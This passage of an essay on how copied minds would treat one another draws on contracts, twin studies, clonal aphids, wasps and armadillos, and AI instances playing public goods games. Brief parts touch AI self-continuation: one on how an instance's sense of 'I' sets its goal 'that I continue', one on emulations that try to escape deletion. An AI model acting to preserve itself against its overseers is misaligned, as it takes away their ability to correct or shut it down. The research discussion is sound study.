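If the owner starts a third copy of Ruth a year later from a state saved before the contract, she can truthfully say that she never agreed to it, and the first two copies never promised her anything. If those two share 1,200 hours of running time a month, admitting her as an equal would cut each of them from 600 hours to 400. Two selfish copies would refuse, however closely she resembles them.

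A person would also compete with her copies for work. Hanson thinks a lawyer might welcome a copy's company but dislike the effect on her wages. Even one lawyer who kept making copies could drive wages in her trade down to the minimum she would accept, and many existing lawyers would lose their jobs.

Suppose Ruth makes copies B and C, and B later makes D and E. By Shulman's argument, B wants D and E, her copy-descendants, to care about each other. But if she is selfish, she has no reason to want them to care about C, because C is only her copy-sibling. If every copy follows this policy, Ruth's descendants end up in many small groups whose members are loyal to each other and selfish towards the other groups. Hanson expects that people who copy themselves at many different times will produce "a zoo of entities", with some families of copies very loyal and others constantly fighting.

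Ruth's training can go wrong if she words its aim carelessly. Suppose she teaches herself to care about "my copy-sibling" as much as about herself. B and C then care about each other, as she intended. But "my" is an indexical, and when B is copied into D and E, they become each other's copy-siblings. If they follow the words they inherited, they will no longer have any special concern for C, even without retraining.

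Ruth could avoid this by training herself to care about "everyone who continues from Ruth as she was at dinner on 3 March". That includes B, C, D, E and any copies they make later. It is a fixed description of the sort in Dai's second design, so it refers to the same people whoever says it. It leaves out the third Ruth, whose saved state is older than the dinner, so Ruth would have to choose an earlier date to include her.

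A contract can also provide for later copies, but only if Ruth signs it before the first copy wakes. She might reserve 300 of the 1,200 hours for copies who don't exist yet. A trustee would have to protect those hours, because nobody else would have a reason to complain if the first two copies used them up. Ruth might also forbid any copy to make more without the family's consent, much as Hanson imagines some families putting decisions about copying under central control. If she made no provision for later copies, the third Ruth could still ask to join as a stranger would, by bringing her own hardware or paying rent.

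### Which goals the remedies repair

In the table, "training" means teaching Ruth to care about her copies' welfare equally, and "contract" means an enforceable agreement between copies who are still selfish.

| Goal | After training | Under a contract |
|---|---|---|
| That I get as much running time as possible | Shared, since both want the larger total | Still splits, but penalties can make the copies choose the larger total |
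| That I get paid without working | Both work | Both work, if somebody can check |
| That I own the house | Neither minds which of them owns it | The copies follow the agreed division, though each would like more |
| That I prove the theorem | Still splits, unless the training covers ambitions too | One copy gets the problem, and the other still wishes she had it |
| That I not lie | Still splits | Still splits, and a copy might have to break a promise to keep her rule |
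| That the fund save lives now, for copies running a year apart | Still splits, unless Ruth replaces "now" with a date | The contract can name the year |
| That I be the only woman Daniel loves | Still rival, unless the training covers this wish too | Still rival, and Daniel hasn't signed anything |

Daniel is the hardest case for both remedies. Neither a contract nor drawing lots can make him love one of the copies. Ruth could instead try to train away her wish to be the one he loves, so that each copy would be just as happy to see him with the other. But she may not want to, and Daniel might be hurt to learn that his wife had trained herself not to care whether she or somebody else was married to him. Ruth could reasonably train herself to share running time without changing her feelings about the marriage, but then both copies will wake up wanting Daniel for themselves.

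## What identical twins, clonal animals and AI instances do

Nobody has copied a person, so evidence about how copies would treat each other has to come from substitutes. Identical twins are the obvious choice because they want what other people want, such as jobs, spouses and long lives, but they start with the same genes, not the same memories. Some insects have lived among their own clones for millions of years, long enough for natural selection to shape how they treat one another. Of the three, only AI instances, which are separate runs of the same model, are deliberately made by copying. Researchers can test them in any game they like, but it is unclear whether an instance has interests of its own.

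### Twins playing games

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each Ruth chose between working and idling. The players' ages ranged from almost eleven to over eighty. Fraternal twins come from two fertilised eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. They are a useful comparison because, like identical twins, they are the same age and usually grow up in the same home. The identical twins cooperated more often and were more likely to keep cooperating as the game went on.

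This fits the idea that identical twins give each other's interests more weight, but a selfish player could also have cooperated. The game lasted long enough for her to fear retaliation, and if she expected her twin to think as she did, she might have cooperated for Hofstadter's reason, that they would probably choose alike. Segal and Hershberger compared the twins' choices with their closeness and the similarity of their IQs, because shared genes might encourage cooperation through either.

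There is better evidence that identical twins think alike. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions for themselves and also tried to coordinate with their twin without discussing it. The study included 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated siblings of the same age. The identical twins agreed more often than either of the other groups. Having a sibling of the same age can't explain the difference, because virtual twins have one too.

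Two Ruths would presumably do better still, since they also have the same memories. If the owner put them in separate rooms and paid them for naming the same city, they would probably both name the one where Ruth grew up. But being able to pick the same answer doesn't help them decide who stays up to finish the grant application, because that decision requires different answers.

*Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* (Loh and Elliott, 1998) reports an experiment in Singapore in which 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of twins, aged seven to nine, pulled for marbles. When the children had to take turns being rewarded, the fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, the identical twins were markedly more competitive, fighting over which end of the apparatus to use even though they had no reward to compete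 for.

Loh and Elliott could not explain the result by how parents said they treated the children, whether the families thought the twins were identical, or how much time the twins spent together. They suggest that neither identical twin is clearly dominant, so who gets her way stays unsettled. The study had only 55 pairs and the result was unexpected, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, it is bad news for copies, who would be even more evenly matched than twins; two copies of Ruth who both wanted the malaria grant might still quarrel over who wrote the introduction.

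Other research found no sign that identical twins are more generous to each other than fraternal twins are. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports on 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs, all about six and a half years old. Each child did a task once for their own benefit and once for their twin's. Identical and fraternal twins performed about equally well when working for their twin.

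In the same experiment, when children worked for themselves, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. When they worked for each other, the resemblance was about the same in both groups. The researchers take this as support for the idea that children are good to a twin who is good to them. If that is right, two copies would start out equally generous but might not stay that way. A copy who felt cheated over the bedtimes might work less hard for the other.

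### Would a twin make a sacrifice?

Researchers expect identical twins to be kinder to each other because of a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection can favour a gene that makes an animal help a relative, even at a cost to itself, because the relative may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

r · B > C.

C is what the helper loses and B is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring. The relatedness r measures how likely the two are to share a gene through common descent. It is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for fraternal twins and other full siblings. Suppose that if a woman helps her twin, she has one fewer child and her twin has 1.5 more, on average. Selection favours helping between identical twins, because 1.5 is more than 1, but not between fraternal twins, because half of 1.5 is only 0.75.

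In this formula, r has the same role as the weight s in Ruth's decisions. But r describes the twins' genes, whereas s describes what a person wants, so a woman could have an identical twin and not care about her at all. Researchers have to ask people or watch them to find out whether s follows r.

In *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017) asked 1,443 middle-aged and older twins in the Spanish region of Murcia, by telephone, to rate their agreement with the statement "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life" from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. The groups did not differ reliably on questions about hitting or hurting somebody to defend the twin.

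The gap of about half a point is small for a doubling of relatedness. Women scored more than a point higher than men, and among fraternal twins, men with a twin sister scored 7.61 while men with a twin brother scored 7.02, although brothers and sisters are equally related. So relatedness is at most one influence among several. Respondents also risked nothing by agreeing on the telephone to die for somebody. Most people in both groups gave high answers, and a real decision might have produced a larger or smaller gap between the groups.

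The usual objection to such comparisons is that people treat identical twins more alike, dress them alike and expect them to be close, so the twins might be living up to expectations. Tornero and colleagues could partly check this because some families had been wrong about which kind of twins they had. The 152 identical twins whose families took them for fraternal scored 7.86, nearly as high as the correctly labelled ones, at 8.03. Fraternal twins scored 7.48 if they knew they were fraternal and 7.68 if they thought they were identical. Scores therefore tracked the twins' genes more closely than their label. But that last group had only 28 people, and twins who look exactly alike will get some of the same treatment whatever their parents call them.

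A feeling of closeness seems to account for much of the difference. In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism* (2017), Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues measured "identity fusion", a gut feeling of being one with somebody else, in 898 twins from the same Spanish register. They used statements such as "I am one with my twin". On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins averaged 7.81, same-sex fraternal twins 6.86 and opposite-sex twins 6.58. Twins who felt more fused also wanted more contact with their twin and were more willing to make sacrifices. Once Vázquez and colleagues took fusion into account, whether the twins were identical mattered much less.

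In one of their studies, they asked whether a twin had ever let the other down by refusing a favour or failing to defend him. Among those who had been let down, identical twins rated their willingness to trust again at 9.59 and fraternal twins at 8.63. Among those who had not, the two groups hardly differed. Copies who forgave each other this readily could recover from a quarrel about the night shift. But selfish copies cooperate over many rounds only if each expects the other to stop cooperating after a betrayal, so a selfish copy who is sure of being forgiven has less reason to cooperate.

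Even so, twins put their children first. In another study, Vázquez and colleagues asked a different group of 226 twins whether they would do more for their twin than for their parents, and more for their twin than for their children. Identical twins averaged 6.00 on the question about parents and 3.86 on the one about children. Fraternal twins averaged 5.01 and 2.97. Once Leo and Nina arrive, we would likewise expect each Ruth to be devoted to the other but more devoted to her own child.

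Vázquez and colleagues point out that this order makes biological sense at the twins' age, because people in their fifties and sixties will have few or no more children, while their sons and daughters may have many. But Hamilton's rule also has a stranger consequence, because an identical twin's child is as closely related to you as your own child. If parents' affections followed relatedness exactly, a mother would love her identical twin's son as much as her own, and the twins would never disagree about which boy should get a place at a good school. Parents' love seems to depend much more on whom they think of as their own child.

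### Shared genes and shared memories

Twins can't show directly what sharing memories would add, but *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues, 2017) provides indirect evidence ("dysphoric" means painful or frightening). The researchers asked 260 identical and 246 fraternal twins about their shared experiences and how fused they felt with their twin. Identical twins tended to feel more fused than fraternal twins. Twins who had shared more experiences also tended to feel more fused, even after the researchers allowed for genes.

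They also ran an experiment with 198 people who weren't selected for being twins. Some wrote about an experience that had shaped them and then imagined meeting someone who shared it. Others wrote about traits they had inherited and then imagined discovering a long-lost sibling. The first group reported feeling far more fused with the imaginary person, with an average score of 32 against the second group's 14. But the second group was willing to make a somewhat larger financial sacrifice, so feeling more fused with someone evidently doesn't always go with being willing to give up more money for them.

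Two Ruths would share every experience up to the evening of the copying, including the worst ones, which no twins do. That could create an extraordinary bond, but it would lack something that soldiers who survived a battle together have, which is the memory of each other being there. Ruth went to her father's funeral alone, and both copies remember going alone. Each knows that the other has the same memory, and that may be enough to create the bond, but nobody has been able to test this.

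Hardship after the copying might do more to bond the copies. Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 380 American veterans of the Vietnam War and found that those with more painful combat experiences felt somewhat more fused with other veterans. Their mathematical model also predicts the strongest effects when groups compete with each other. An owner who threatened to delete all the Ruths might therefore make them more loyal to each other. If he instead said he would keep only one, they would still have reason to fear deletion, but they would be competing with each other to survive.

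### Soldiers and armadillos

Hamilton's rule predicts that when relatedness (r) is 1, an animal will give up any number of its own offspring, as some insects do, if its clones gain more than it loses.

Many aphids reproduce for several generations without mating, so a colony can consist of one female's clones. In certain species, some of the young become soldiers that attack insects trying to eat the colony. In the most specialised species, the soldiers never grow up to reproduce. If a soldier could have had 20 offspring, selection favours its sacrifice when its clones have at least 21 more as a result, whereas ordinary full siblings would need to have more than 40 extra.

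The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays an egg inside the egg of a moth. As the caterpillar grows, the wasp's egg divides into a thousand or more embryos, a process called polyembryony. Most of the embryos become ordinary larvae, which eat the caterpillar and turn into adult wasps. A minority develop early into soldiers, which attack competitors inside the caterpillar and die without reproducing. The mother often lays a male egg and a female egg in the same host, and the female soldiers then kill many of their brothers. The brothers are close relatives of the soldiers but not clones of them, and they eat food that the soldiers' clonal sisters could have had.

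These soldiers are about the closest thing in nature to Shulman's superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. A soldier only has to behave in a way that helped its ancestors' clones reproduce. It doesn't need to care about its sisters or know that it has any.

Nine-banded armadillos are also born as clones, in litters of four that develop from a single embryo. *Polyembryony in Armadillos* treats this as a chance to look for kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, in a mammal. If full relatedness were enough to produce altruism, the quadruplets should be devoted to each other.

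There is little evidence that armadillo clones have the opportunity to help each other. Near Tallahassee, Florida, adult clones lived further apart than young ones did. Binns, Loughry and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial genetic structure within a population of nine-banded armadillos in western Mississippi*, wrote that it was still unclear whether littermates stay together as adults. Armadillos may have identical quadruplets for a reason unrelated to cooperation. The uterus seems to have room for only one fertilised egg to implant, so splitting that egg allows a larger litter.

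Armadillos fit Hamilton's rule. Their relatedness (r) is the same as the wasps', but the benefit they can give each other (B) is probably small, because an armadillo digging for insects on its own can do little for a sister half a mile away. Wasp larvae packed into one caterpillar can help each other a great deal, and an enemy that gets in threatens all of them. Genetic identity only determines how much a benefit to a clone counts. For helping to evolve, there must also be a benefit, and enough generations of selection to produce animals that provide it.

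Human twins are more like the armadillos in this respect. Only about one birth in 250 produces identical twins, so selection had little chance to give people a special motive for helping a clone. The closeness of identical twins more likely comes from feelings that evolved for ordinary siblings. Tornero and colleagues discuss physical resemblance and familiarity from growing up together as cues that could trigger those feelings. Both cues are unusually strong in identical twins.

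A copied person would trigger the first cue if she had a body like the original's, and perhaps the second, since the two copies would seem very familiar to each other. But their feelings would still be the ones that evolved for siblings, who share some interests and compete over others. If copies are ever as loyal as wasp soldiers, it will probably be because somebody selected them for loyalty. An employer could do this in a few years, rather than the millions it took in wasps, by continuing to copy the emulations that accepted deletion and no longer copying those that tried to escape.

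### What an AI instance could mean by "me"

AI instances are in a situation closer to Ruth's, although they have no genes to share. A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. The instances begin with the same dispositions and then see different conversations.

An instance's idea of "me" can vary even more than Ruth's. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues write that an AI can take itself to be an instance, a model or a persona, meaning the character it presents to users. For the goal "that I continue", the result of the pencil test depends on which of these "I" refers to. If "I" is the instance, each instance has a different goal, because each conversation ends separately. If "I" is the model, all the instances share the goal, and closing one conversation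 doesn't defeat it. If "I" is the persona, they also share the goal, and new weights would satisfy it if they preserved the character.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether telling a model that it is playing against itself changes how it plays a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players get 10 points and decide how many to put in a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so for each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, a selfish player would contribute nothing, and a player who valued the other's points more than a quarter as much as its own would contribute everything. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

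In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4o played against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played against Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own payoff, or just to play by the rules. They ran 100 games of each combination. In the second study, they reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models to explain their choices or reminding them each round whom they were playing.

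The table shows how many more points per round, on average, each model contributed when it thought it was playing itself.

| Model | First study, both told to put the group first | First study, both told to be selfish | Second study, both told to put the group first | Second study, both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
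| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The results for selfish models in the first study fit the idea that likeness encourages cooperation. They have at least three possible explanations. A model told to maximise "your" payoff might interpret "you" to include every instance of itself, and so count the other player's points as its own. It might count only its own points but expect an identical player to choose as it does. Or it might expect a player like itself to answer generosity with generosity in later rounds. Long and Teplica found that the models seldom mentioned playing themselves when they explained their choices, though they sometimes wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities. That fits the second and third explanations slightly better than the first, but a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it acted.

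None of the three explains why models that were supposed to put the group first contributed less when playing themselves than when playing a stranger. A player who cares about the total should contribute everything, whoever the other player is. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of being let down. Some may also have been suspicious of the instructions. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained that this was its seventh reminder about the rules and about playing "Claude Sonnet 4", and that the reminders seemed to emphasise competition.

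Long and Teplica consider the effects only slightly weaker in the second study than in the first, but the drop in their averages looks larger. The largest difference for any model and any pair of instructions was 4.2 points in the first study and 1.3 in the second. In each study, only five or six of the nine pairs of instructions gave statistically significant results. Much of the effect apparently depended on how the researchers asked the question.

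In the third study, four instances of one model, all with the same instructions, actually played each other. They were told they were facing other AI agents in 50 games and told the truth in another 50. This is the closest of all these experiments to a game between copies, and the effect on public-spirited models was reversed. Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told the truth, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Selfish instances of Qwen3 also contributed more throughout the game. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

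The players were equally alike in both versions of the third study, so likeness alone can't explain the change. The instances' beliefs about each other made the difference, as they would for two Ruths deciding whether to treat their similarity as a reason to work. Even identical instances with identical instructions could make different choices, because Long and Teplica ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to their answers.

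Selfish instances of Llama 4 began holding back points earlier and contributed significantly less when they knew they were playing copies of themselves than when they thought they were playing strangers. One possible reason is that a player who intends to stop contributing near the end can expect an identical player to have the same plan, which gives each a reason to stop a little sooner. Doubts about the other players have the same effect in Bob Wolf's dilemma of the buttons.

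Reasoning can also make cooperation less likely. Long and Teplica cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which seven language models played a similar game. Models built to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often kept their points, while the others mostly cooperated. Twenty copies of such a model might all decide to keep their points and end up with fewer than if they had all cooperated, like the twenty copies of Sidney Nagel.

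Copied people may not behave like these models, for several reasons. The models had no use for the points. Their selfishness came from a sentence in their instructions, and another sentence could remove it, whereas Ruth's comes from her evolutionary past and forty years of looking after herself. She also remembers an evening before the copying, when both copies were her future. An instance has no such memory because it starts with its instructions and a set of weights. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

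Wei Dai's example of the egoist, in which only one copy chooses, suggests a cleaner test for AI instances and twins. Because the other player has no choice to make, thinking alike would give the chooser no reason to be generous. Hiding the chooser's identity from the other player would also remove the hope of being repaid. Researchers could run this test with identical twins for real money and vary the amounts to measure s. For AI instances, they would first need to find something that an instance minds losing.
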